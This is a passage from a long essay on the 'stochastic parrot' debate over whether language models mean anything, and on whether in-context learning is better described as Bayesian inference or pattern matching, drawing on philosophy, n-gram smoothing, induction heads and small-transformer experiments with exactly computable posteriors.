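One reply is that relations among words have to connect with the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that theories tying words to concepts in speakers' minds, instead of to objects, loosen the link to the world but don't explain how a model's words get their meanings. It argues that even a theory that defines a word's meaning by the inferences the word permits needs some interaction with the world. For example, someone has to point at an animal and say "this is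 a cat" to connect the word's role with perception and action.

Part of this disagreement is about how to define "meaning". If meaning requires communicative intent by definition, even a perfect grasp of conceptual roles isn't enough. But people ordinarily say that someone who can define "prime number", give examples and use the term in proofs knows a good deal about what it means. Piantadosi and Hill's argument therefore makes the phrase "without any reference to meaning" look too sweeping. The argument doesn't show that a given model has the right conceptual roles. They say researchers must look inside the model to find out whether it does.

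### Does training text contain only form?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, challenge the premise that a model's input is only form. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's head. For example, a person called Lucy may never have met the Italian mathematician Peano, and her only belief about him may be false. That belief is still about Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training strings also have a history of people using them to refer to things, which may be enough for the model's words to refer.

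*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that borrowing a name takes more than exposure to it. It cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Lucy has that intention, but a language model arguably has no intentions at all. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. Its strength depends largely on how demanding the intention has to be, since Lucy probably never thinks about her use of the name and just uses it as others do.

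*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* grants that inherited histories may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but finds externalism incomplete. These histories also make no difference to a model's behaviour. Suppose people wrote one collection of text and a random process produced an identical copy. Two models trained on them, one on each, with the same starting weights and procedure would end up identical, yet on the externalist view only the first model's words would refer. Even if a model's words do refer in this way, that cannot explain why it predicts or reasons well.

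In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line commentary on the 2021 passage, Salvaggio (2026) considers the passage's claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Much of the internet consists of people doing exactly that, so the claim is true only if the written words don't carry the intentions behind them, which is Salvaggio's view. Salvaggio also discusses a model with access to live train times, and concludes that this access makes little difference to meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text.

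That conclusion is open to doubt. A live timetable changes when a train is late, so the train affects the model's answer causally, much as it might affect the answer of a person reading the departure board. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that learn only from form, and it applies less clearly to models that also train on images, act through software or learn from human ratings. For Salvaggio, the hardest part of the passage to accept is its denial that the text reflects any model of the reader's mind, because companies use human feedback to fit a model's responses to an imagined reader.

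### Can form reveal what words are about?

Even if meaning links words to the world and training supplies only text, the text might reveal part of that link. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) uses mathematical proof to study the limits of learning meaning this way. To illustrate, suppose a large collection of text gives the straight-line distance between every pair of towns in a country. A learner who had never seen a town could use these distances to work out the towns' relative positions. But the learner couldn't tell whether the map was a mirror image, which direction was north, or that the points stood for places where people live.

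Bender and Koller could say that this map only summarises the text and that nobody has connected it to the country. Their critics could say that someone who can work out which town lies between two others has learned part of what the sentences are about. Both descriptions fit the facts. But the example shows that learning from form can involve far more than remembering which words occur together, because someone can use the map to answer questions that no sentence in the collection answers.

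Van Duijn and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick (2023) considers the question empirical and argues that researchers should study whether models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that it was far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but that they knew of no conclusive reason why they couldn't.

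### How Bender and Mitchell explain the phrase in 2026

Both Bender and Mitchell published clarifications in 2026. Bender's post of May 2026, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, presents the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a description of what language models are, not an empirical hypothesis about what they can do. On this view, new abilities haven't disproved it, and critics are wrong to call it unfalsifiable because that complaint applies only to hypotheses. Bender regards a model's new output as a remix of its training text. This explanation fits an earlier remark in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, where Bender calls the phrase "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems don't understand.

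Mitchell's post of March 2026, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, applies the phrase only to language models, not to "AI" in general. This follows the 2021 paper's definition of a language model as a system trained on string prediction. A program that plays chess or predicts protein shapes is not a stochastic parrot in this sense. It is less clear how the phrase applies to a product that combines a language model with search, image recognition and other software. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* extends the underlying claim to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose language models it describes as "only manipulating linguistic form".

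Some descriptions can be checked without an experiment. Anyone can see that a bicycle has no engine, and no experiment is needed to confirm that developers trained a network to predict tokens. But the 2021 passage also denies that the text has any basis in a model of the world, and nobody can verify that by reading the training objective. In the train-journey example, the equivalent would be a network that learned a country's layout from distances and used it to answer questions. Researchers could look for such a layout inside the network, alter it, and see whether the answers changed. Bender's defence therefore works for the claims about training and communicative intent, but not for the claim about a model of the world.

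In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender offers an alternative hypothesis to the claim that models can reason. On this hypothesis, the systems model the distribution of word forms, and the people who test them mistake this for reasoning. Bender adds that a high benchmark score doesn't establish a general ability unless someone can explain how the system produces its answers. Claims that models use a Bayesian mechanism require the same kind of explanation.

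In 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the phrase "stochastic parrot" by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". If people also learn to speak by picking up patterns, the label might not distinguish models from people. Bender replies that comparing brains to computers is only the latest in a series of technological metaphors, after hydraulic machines, pianos and telephone wiring. Bender also holds that people interpret language by asking what the author must have been trying to convey. This distinguishes people from models if models have nothing comparable, but whether models represent a writer's aims is again partly a question about their internal workings.

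### From the parrot to a testable hypothesis

The pattern-matching hypothesis comes from taking the image of stitching literally. If a model produces text by joining sequences it has already seen, it should fail when its training data contain nothing similar to the prompt, because it has nothing suitable to join. The octopus example suggests this reading, since the octopus fails exactly when the conversation turns to something unfamiliar, such as the catapult or the bear.

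A test of whether a model only repeats patterns has to change a prompt's surface while keeping the underlying problem the same. Suppose a prompt replaces the digits 0 to 9 with ten invented symbols, explains which symbol stands for which digit, and asks for a sum. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the string almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text. If the model only repeats patterns, its accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing, whereas a model that can apply the rules of addition to the new symbols should do much better. A small drop would be hard to interpret because decoding the symbols adds work. Researchers would therefore also need a comparison task with the same number of steps and familiar symbols.

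Testing the hypothesis also requires researchers to choose a measure of resemblance before they see the results. A sentence about a walrus repairing a telescope may be new word for word, but its grammar is common. If "pattern" can mean something as abstract as "read the stated rule and apply it to the next input", every success counts as pattern matching and the hypothesis predicts nothing.

The pattern-matching hypothesis is stronger than Bender's claim, which is that models manipulate form without meaning. She sets no limit on how well they can do it. A remix can be an entirely new sequence and also correct, so both successes and failures on unfamiliar prompts would fit her description. Critics of the parrot account now cite models' proofs of previously unsolved problems. These proofs count against the claim that models need a close match in their training data, but they don't show that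 a model has communicative intent. The 2021 paper's remark that models succeed only at tasks that can be solved by manipulating form comes closest to a prediction, but it becomes one only when someone names a task that can't be solved that way.

### An exact posterior without meaning

A system could satisfy the posterior account perfectly and still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. For example, people on two islands might toss coins and write down the results. Each coin has its own bias, and every bias is equally likely. People on the eastern island write "zig" for heads and "zag" for tails, while people on the western island do the reverse.

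With a uniform prior, a particular record of n tosses that contains k zigs has the probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

on both islands. Swapping heads and tails turns a bias of θ into 1 − θ, and the uniform prior gives these two biases equal weight, so the islands produce every possible text with exactly the same probability. A predictor that reaches the lowest possible loss on the eastern records is therefore also ideal for the western ones. After 7 zigs in 10 tosses, it gives "zig" a probability of 8/12 in either case, which is the exact posterior predictive.

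The text "zig zig zag" nevertheless describes different events on the two islands. After 7 zigs, an eastern islander concludes that the coin favours heads, and a western islander concludes that it favours tails. The predictor does the same calculation for both islands, and that calculation doesn't determine which conclusion is right. Its posterior over the rate at which "zig" appears is exact but doesn't include the relation between "zig" and the coin, which is the meaning by Bender and Koller's definition.

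Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the history of the records determines what the words mean, so a predictor trained on eastern text uses "zig" for heads. Piantadosi and Hill could object that a language of two interchangeable words is too simple to be a fair example. In English, "hot" occurs more often with "fire" and "cold" with "ice", and a model that learned many such relations would have much more to distinguish the words by. Both replies defend the possibility that language models mean something, but neither derives meaning from the accuracy of the posterior. The first, externalist reply relies on where the text came from, and the second, conceptual-role reply relies on how the system represents the relations among its words.

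## Whether Bayesian inference and pattern matching exclude each other

The predictor in the zig-and-zag example needs only two counts, and its forecasts are exactly Bayesian. It is also a pattern matcher, because it favours whatever has been frequent so far. Both descriptions fit some much more useful language models, including several from before neural networks became dominant.

### Counting which word follows which

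A bigram model records how often each word follows each other word in its training text. Suppose the vocabulary has five words, and "cat" has occurred four times, three times before "sat" and once before "ran". The raw frequencies give "sat" a probability of 3/4, "ran" 1/4, and the other three words zero. Four observations are too few to rule those words out, and the loss is infinite if one of them comes next. A simple fix is to add one to every count, which gives "sat" (3 + 1)/(4 + 5) = 4/9, "ran" 2/9, and the other words 1/9 each.

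An exact Bayesian would make the same forecasts. The hypotheses are all the possible sets of probabilities for the word after "cat", and the prior, a uniform Dirichlet distribution, treats every set as equally likely. A set that gives "sat" the probability p and "ran" the probability q produces the four observed words, in their order, with probability p³q. The average of p over all the sets, weighted by p³q, is 4/9. With a vocabulary of two words, the same calculation gives Laplace's rule for the coin.

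A program can do nothing but count and still predict like a Bayesian. A bigram model, for example, joins words according to how often they have occurred together, so it fits the image of the stochastic parrot about as well as any program could. Its predictions are also the posterior predictive under a stated prior. Its posterior is over the word probabilities behind the training text, which makes it closer to a posterior over weights than to one over latent tasks.

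Adding one to every count works poorly for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a model that predicts each word from the two before it has 125 trillion probabilities to estimate, and nearly all of its counts are zero. One of the most successful repairs was interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed discount d from every positive count and gives the freed probability to a forecast from a shorter context:

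P(w | u) = max(0, c(u, w) − d)/c(u) + (d t(u)/c(u)) P(w | u′)

Here c(u, w) is the number of times word w followed context u, c(u) is the total for that context, t(u) is the number of different words that followed it, and u′ is the context without its earliest word. In the cat example, with d = 0.5 and a shorter-context forecast of 1/5 for each word, "sat" gets 0.675. The method makes the shorter-context forecast in an odd way, by counting how many different words have come before w rather than how often w has occurred. "Kong" may be common in a text, but if it always follows "Hong", it is a bad guess after any other word.

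Teh (2006), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, derived this formula from a Pitman-Yor process prior. This prior suits natural language because it favours distributions with a few very common words and many rare ones. It also favours similar probabilities after a long context and after the same context without its earliest word. Exact inference with this prior requires averaging over many possible histories of how the observed words arose. Teh replaced the average with one simple case and recovered the Kneser-Ney formula exactly, including its odd way of counting. With a discount of zero, the prior becomes a Dirichlet distribution and the added counts return.

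It is easy to find a Bayesian justification for a method that already works, but Teh's could also be tested. If Kneser-Ney smoothing only approximates Bayesian inference, then more accurate inference with the same prior should predict text better, and it did on news articles with training sets of roughly 2 to 14 million words. However, a modified version of Kneser-Ney, with separate discounts for small counts, did slightly better than Teh's model. The Dirichlet prior did badly in a further test, although inference from it is just as Bayesian, so the choice of prior mattered a great deal.

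### Matching and copying inside a transformer

Bigram and Kneser-Ney models take their counts from training text. A transformer can also use repetitions within the prompt, and the best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, weights the earlier positions and brings forward information from those with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers together complete a repeated sequence. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and each name is a single token, the two heads make the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

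1. In an earlier layer, one head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records. The record at "Dursley" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the token from that position, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

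*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process needs two layers because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information at the start. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before that.

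Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which is a broader measure than improvement from worked examples. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits in a short stretch of training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same stretch. One-layer models showed neither change until Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such test for their largest models, where the evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that another change at the same point in training could have produced both the induction heads and the larger drop in loss.

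Later research has found that models copy in more than one way. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and matter for tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a purpose-built copying component copy random sequences better than ordinary transformers do, with far fewer induction heads.

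An induction head literally matches patterns, but this doesn't support the pattern-matching hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about resemblance to the training data and an induction head matches one part of the prompt with another. An induction head works for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are very unlikely to occur in any training text.

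### Transformers trained on random Markov chains

Copying a single earlier continuation is a crude forecast, but a head that weighs all the earlier continuations can do much better. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence had 100 tokens and came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens. Edelman and colleagues drew the chain's probabilities from the uniform Dirichlet prior of the cat example. Apart from a small correction for the first token, the ideal forecast that token j will follow token i is therefore

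(c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i in the sequence so far, N_i is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of possible tokens. The arithmetic is the same as for "sat" and "ran", but the counts now come from the prompt and the posterior is over latent tasks, because each chain is a task.

The networks were transformers with two attention layers. To find out how they made their forecasts, Edelman and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the networks' outputs and those of simple strategies. The networks went through three stages:

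1. They gave every token the same probability.
2. They predicted from how often each token had occurred in the sequence, ignoring the order.
3. They predicted from which tokens had followed the current one, and came close to the Bayes-optimal loss.

After the sequence "a b a b a b a", a network in the second stage gives "a" a slightly higher probability than "b", because four of the seven letters are "a". In the third stage, it should give "b" a probability of about 4/5, because "b" followed each of the three earlier "a"s.

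The loss fell quickly at the start, hardly changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again as the third stage began. All ten runs with different random seeds followed this pattern, although the timing varied. The simple strategy of the second stage seems to delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains for which overall token frequencies were useless, the networks learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The researchers also tried sequences of 200 tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. Transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages and again approached the ideal forecast, while those with one head per layer predicted no better than a method that counts pairs.

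The attention weights of the two-layer networks show how they do it. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If "b" followed "a" three times and "c" followed it once, equal weights on those four positions give "b" three quarters of the total. The network therefore counts by matching and copying. This procedure doesn't list possible chains or assign them probabilities, yet its outputs are close to the posterior predictive. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues list the study under mechanistic explanations of in-context learning, separately from Bayesian ones, but describe its result as an approach to the Bayes optimum.

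How closely the networks match the prior's "+1" is less certain. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can compute the raw frequencies, which leave out the added counts. Their experiments measured forecasts at the last token, where the raw frequencies and the Bayesian forecasts differ little. If one token has followed another 20 times out of 33 in a chain with three tokens, the raw frequency is 0.61 and the Bayesian forecast is 0.58. After a single observation, however, the raw frequency of the observed successor is 1 and the Bayesian forecast is 1/2, so measurements at the start of the sequence would be a much stricter test.

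Edelman and colleagues used a new chain for every sequence, so memorising chains couldn't help their networks. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, varied the number of training chains from 1 to 10,000, with 30 possible tokens per chain, and tested the networks on 10,000 new chains. With few training chains, the networks memorised the chains' probabilities and failed on new ones. With many chains, narrow networks learned neither the chains nor a general method. Wide networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to estimating the probabilities of unseen chains from the prompt, and developed induction heads. Even a single chain was enough for networks to learn to do this if Lepage and colleagues randomly relabelled its tokens for each sequence.

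Exact Bayesian inference can produce the same predictions as memorising. If the prior covers only one training chain, the Bayesian has nothing to infer and predicts from that chain's fixed probabilities. If the prior covers 10,000 particular chains, the Bayesian treats any new chain as a mixture of those 10,000. The wide networks behaved more like a Bayesian whose prior covers every possible chain. Their success counts against the strictest posterior account, and also against the pattern-matching hypothesis if resemblance means closeness to a particular training chain. Regression experiments raise the same issue with numerical rules.

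Lepage and colleagues also found that errors grew when the new chains had different statistics from the training chains, for example when each token had more likely successors. This result is harder to interpret, because both a pattern matcher and a Bayesian who kept the prior from training would do worse on less familiar chains. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to calculate how much worse that Bayesian would do and compare this with the network's errors.

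### Priors chosen after the results

If so many systems count as Bayesian, the label may not exclude anything. A forecaster could see the same three "sat" and one "ran", give "sat" a probability of only 1/10, and still count as Bayesian, however irrational that looks. A Dirichlet prior can add any positive amount to each word's count, and one that adds 1 to "sat" and a total of 35 to the other words gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 36) = 1/10. Some prior of this kind fits any single forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

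Psychologists argued about this problem well before anyone applied it to language models. In the 2000s, many explained human perception and judgement as Bayesian inference. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that such models had too few constraints. They said researchers seldom measured the environment that the prior was meant to describe, and often built strong assumptions into their choice of hypotheses. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, added that researchers could alter the prior, the likelihood or the assumed penalties for errors until a model fitted. They argued that if the data had been different, another Bayesian model would still have supported the conclusion that the mind is close to optimal. They also complained that Bayesian models rarely predicted behaviour better than simpler alternatives.

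Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific task, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and scientists keep or drop it depending on how useful those models are. Griffiths and colleagues count evolution by natural selection and the germ theory of disease as frameworks too. They accept that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts but deny that they have more than rival models. A designer of a neural network also chooses an architecture, a learning procedure and training examples, while a Bayesian at least has to state the prior openly.

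They also point to research that fixed the prior in advance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) wanted to show that people make good use of the real distributions of quantities when predicting them. They first collected data on those distributions and derived the model's predictions from the data, so they couldn't adjust the prior to fit people's answers. Chater, Goodman and colleagues made a similar defence against Jones and Love in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, saying that Bayesian researchers do compare rival models and study algorithms.

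Griffiths and colleagues deny that their main aim is to show that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that, in practice, researchers also take a successful Bayesian model as evidence of optimality. The critics are right that a fit obtained by adjusting the prior is weak evidence, but the Tenenbaum study shows that researchers can avoid such adjustment. A general verdict on "Bayesian models" is therefore of little use, because much depends on how researchers chose the prior in each study.

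In their 2012 reply, Griffiths and colleagues describe a result by Shi and co-authors (2010) showing that recalling stored examples according to their similarity to the present case can approximate Bayesian inference. The stored examples serve as the prior, and similarity serves as the likelihood. In the earlier problem with a bag of coins, a person might remember ten coins, five fair and five with a bias of 0.7, and weight each by how probable it makes the observed 7 heads in 10 tosses. Using only memory and this measure of fit, the person would forecast a 0.64 chance of heads on the next toss, which is exactly the posterior predictive probability.

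Griffiths has since taken the same approach to language models. The 2025 paper with Lake and other colleagues uses Bayes' rule to describe the problem without specifying the procedure for solving it. An advantage of applying this method to language models rather than people is that researchers can choose a small network's entire training data, and so set its prior before they run the test.

### What each claim has to fix in advance

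The posterior account makes predictions only if researchers specify the possible tasks and their prior probabilities before seeing the results. In an experiment with synthetic data, these can come from the process that generated the training sequences. Nobody knows the prior behind internet text, but researchers can estimate one from some of a model's forecasts and test it on others. If a model gives "sat" a probability of 4/9 in the cat example, and a researcher assumes a Dirichlet prior that adds the same amount to every count, that amount must be one. After six "sat" and two "ran", the model should then give "sat" a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54. A forecast of 0.75 would refute that prior.

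A test of the pattern-matching hypothesis could measure resemblance by the longest run of tokens that the prompt shares with any training document, and set a threshold below which a model should fail. In the Markov experiments, the measure could be the difference between a test chain's probabilities and those of the nearest training chain.

The two claims make the same predictions for most everyday prompts, because common tasks have a high prior probability and also resemble a lot of text in the training data. An experiment to distinguish the claims therefore has to vary prior probability and resemblance to the training data separately. The table shows where the predictions differ.

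| Observation | Posterior account with a fixed prior | Pattern-matching hypothesis with a fixed measure |
|---|---|---|
| The prior includes the task, but the prompt looks unlike the training text | The model succeeds once the examples identify the task | The model fails |
| The prior excludes the task, but the prompt looks like the training text | More examples never lead the model to the right rule | The model may succeed |
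| A task becomes more common in training, but the closest training text stays the same | The model's forecasts shift towards that task by an amount Bayes' rule gives | The forecasts don't change |
| The examples fit several tasks | The forecast is a particular weighted average | The forecast follows the most similar training text |
| Exchangeable examples appear in a new order | The forecast stays the same | The forecast may change if one order looks more familiar |

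The earlier corpus can illustrate the prediction about more common tasks. When task B accounted for 10% of the documents, two examples raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.64. If B accounted for 20%, the same two examples should raise it to 0.80. A pattern matcher that relies only on the closest training text would make the same prediction in both cases. One that also considers how often similar text occurs might behave like the Bayesian, as the bigram model does, and then this test couldn't distinguish them.

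Some results cannot distinguish between the two claims. If a model learns a task that the prior excludes, from a prompt unlike anything in training, then both the specified prior and the pattern-matching hypothesis are wrong. If it fails at such a task, as with the unfamiliar concepts in Xie and colleagues' experiment, we would expect the failure under either claim. None of these results would test the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender presents as a description.

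The choice of hypotheses also matters when a prompt uses unfamiliar symbols. If the specified tasks treat all symbols alike, replacing digits with invented signs shouldn't affect the posterior once the prompt has explained them. If some tasks are tied to particular symbols, the invented signs are evidence about the task, and a Bayesian could do worse with them too. Defenders of the posterior account who decide between these options only after seeing the model fail are choosing the prior after the fact, which is the practice Bowers and Davis complained about.

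## Small models tested against posteriors that can be calculated exactly

Training on synthetic sequences lets researchers fix the prior in advance, and Agarwal and colleagues used this to design "Bayesian wind tunnels". In these tests, researchers can calculate the exact posterior at every step, and there are far too many possible tasks for a network to memorise. Every training and test sequence comes from a newly drawn task.

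Agarwal and colleagues mainly measure the entropy of a forecast, which is its uncertainty in bits. A forecast that gives eight outcomes equal probability has an entropy of three bits, and one that is certain of a single outcome has an entropy of zero. At each position they compare the entropy of the network's forecast with that of the exact Bayesian forecast, then average the absolute differences. They also measure KL divergence, because two different forecasts can have the same entropy, as a 70% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails do.

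### Pairing 20 inputs with 20 outputs

In the simplest task, the hidden rule is a bijection, which matches each of 20 inputs to a different output from a set of 20. The network receives input-output pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, all equally likely, and training covers fewer than ten million of them.

After k − 1 pairs, 20 − k + 1 outputs are still unused. The bijections that fit the pairs split evenly among these outputs, so the posterior predictive gives each unused output a probability of 1/(20 − k + 1) and every used one a probability of zero. The entropy is

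log₂(20 − k + 1)

| Pairs seen | Unused outputs | Entropy (bits) | Drop due to the latest pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.32 | – |
| 1 | 19 | 4.25 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last pair causes a drop of one bit, though the paper's text describes that drop for every pair. This mistake doesn't affect the results, because the researchers calculated the errors from the correct formula.

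A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections. The KL divergence between its predictions and the exact ones was about 0.001 bits. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) of similar size, which takes in the whole prompt at once and has neither attention nor memory, had an entropy error of 1.85 bits.

### Tracking a hidden state

In the second task the hidden quantity changes during a sequence, unlike the bijection, which stays fixed. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A transition matrix T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and an emission matrix E gives the probability of each symbol in each state. A header at the start of the sequence supplies both matrices, so the network only has to infer the current state from the symbols so far.

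The exact solution is the forward algorithm, which repeats one update for every symbol:

P(s | all symbols) = E(o | s) Σ T(s | s′) P(s′ | earlier symbols) / Z

Here o is the newest symbol, s is a possible current state, and the sum runs over the possible previous states s′. The sum carries the old probabilities forward one step. E then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the new symbol, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

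Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and keeps its state 90% of the time. It prints "x" 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, and otherwise prints "y". If both states are equally likely at the start, an "x" raises the probability of A to 80%. The machine may then switch, which lowers the probability of A to 74% before the next symbol appears. If that symbol is "y", the probability of A falls to 42%.

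Agarwal and colleagues trained a nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million weights on sequences of 20 symbols. Its entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.0288 bits at 50. The error grew smoothly past the 20th symbol, which they take as evidence that the network learned a procedure it can apply at any position. But the error at 50 symbols was nearly 400 times the error at 20, whereas the forward algorithm is exact at any length.

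They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50. A network can therefore come very close to the posterior at the lengths it trained on without learning a procedure that works at longer ones.

Some details of the design are unclear. Agarwal and colleagues describe the header as ten tokens, but the two matrices contain 50 numbers. The matrices have ten rows in total, so each token might encode a row of five probabilities, but they don't specify this in the task description. If the tokens came from an ordinary small vocabulary, they would lose most of the detail in the matrices, and an error of 0.000075 bits would be very hard to explain. The starting probabilities of the states also vary between sequences, but the header as described doesn't include them.

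Two of the reported figures for this task also conflict. They are an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (0.00016 bits) and an average total variation distance of 0.018, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to 0.0074 for a KL divergence that small, so at least one figure must be wrong, though either would still indicate a close match.

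Agarwal and colleagues then compared four kinds of network, including an LSTM and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They added a recall task, in which the network receives 16 cue-target pairs and must then supply the target for a given cue.

| Network | Entropy error, bijections (bits) | Entropy error, hidden states (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
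| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The LSTM nearly matched the transformer on bijections, so this task doesn't require attention. It did no better than the MLP on hidden states and no better than guessing on recall. Agarwal and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing three abilities: gathering evidence about something fixed, tracking something that changes, and looking up a stored item by its content. They add that the table shows what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the most it could achieve.

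The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, about 650 times that of the other transformer, although the two were almost the same size. If the set-up can make that much difference, Mamba's lead of 0.025 bits is weak evidence about how Mamba and transformers compare.

### Choosing between classes of functions

In the bijection task, the network does not have to infer what kind of rule applies. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) adds that step. For each sequence, a program first chooses between two classes of functions with equal probability, then draws a function from the chosen class.

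One comparison is between rotations and all bijections on 16 symbols. A rotation adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15, as the hours on a clock do after 12. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ bijections. The network might see the pairs 3→8, 10→15 and 14→3, which all fit a rotation by 5.

1. The first pair has a probability of 1/16 under either class, so it provides no evidence.
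2. A rotation that sends 3 to 8 must send 10 to 15. An arbitrary bijection does so with a probability of 1/15, because 15 outputs are still unused.
3. The same rotation must send 14 to 3. An arbitrary bijection does so with a probability of 1/14.

The Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence under the rotation class divided by its probability under the class of all bijections, is 15 × 14 = 210. Since the classes were equally likely at the start, the posterior probability of a rotation is 210/211, or 0.995. The rotation's answer for the next input has a probability of 99.6%, and the forecast's entropy is about 0.06 bits. A Bayesian who considered only arbitrary bijections would still have 3.70 bits of uncertainty. Bayes' rule favours rotations here without any separate preference for simple rules, because the class of all bijections spreads its probability over many more functions.

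A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task well when the symbols were the integers 0 to 15, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits. The error fell to 0.008 bits in a network with 25 million weights and 0.005 in one with 152 million. When a new pair contradicted the rotation, the small network's forecast became uncertain again in a single step, as it should.

Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and gave the new order in a header. The network's error rose to 1.28 bits. It still ruled out outputs that had already been used, but it didn't detect rotations. A network with 316 million weights did little better, at 1.17 bits. More than three times as much training didn't help a network with 25 million weights.

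In one control, Dalal and colleagues used arbitrary labels but kept their meanings the same in every sequence. The error was only 0.009 bits, so the network needed stable meanings rather than integers. In another, a network learned to translate labels into integers from the header with 100% accuracy. The difficulty was in combining this translation with addition. A network that had to read the header and also add a given number was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

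The network did not have this difficulty with involutions, which are functions that swap symbols in pairs. If an involution sends 3 to 8, it must also send 8 to 3. To detect this, a network only has to match the current input to an earlier output and retrieve the input that was paired with it. This resembles the matching and copying done by an induction head, although Dalal and colleagues didn't look for one inside the network. The table shows entropy errors for three classes of function, each with all bijections as the competing class.

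| Class of functions | Same integers in every sequence (bits) | New labels in every sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a fixed number | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swaps | 0.011 | 0.009 |

Swaps are a subset of all bijections, so a network might do well just by preferring the smaller class until something contradicts it. Dalal and colleagues therefore also compared swaps with functions that move symbols around in groups of three, a class that shares no functions with swaps. The entropy error was about 0.08 bits with either kind of label, and the network's implicit class probabilities were within about 0.001 of the exact ones.

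Even with integers, the network failed at some arithmetic. Its error was 1.11 bits on functions that multiply by one number and then add another. Dalal and colleagues ruled out size as the explanation because a network nine times as large did no better. They didn't try the training schedule that had helped with rotations, so another training method might succeed.

The results on the relabelled tasks fit neither account well. An exact Bayesian with the training prior would succeed at both rotations and swaps. A system that needed a prompt to share long runs of tokens with its training data would fail at both, because the labels are new each time. The network succeeded only at swaps. Its success depended on whether training had produced the calculation the task required, which neither the prior nor surface resemblance determines.

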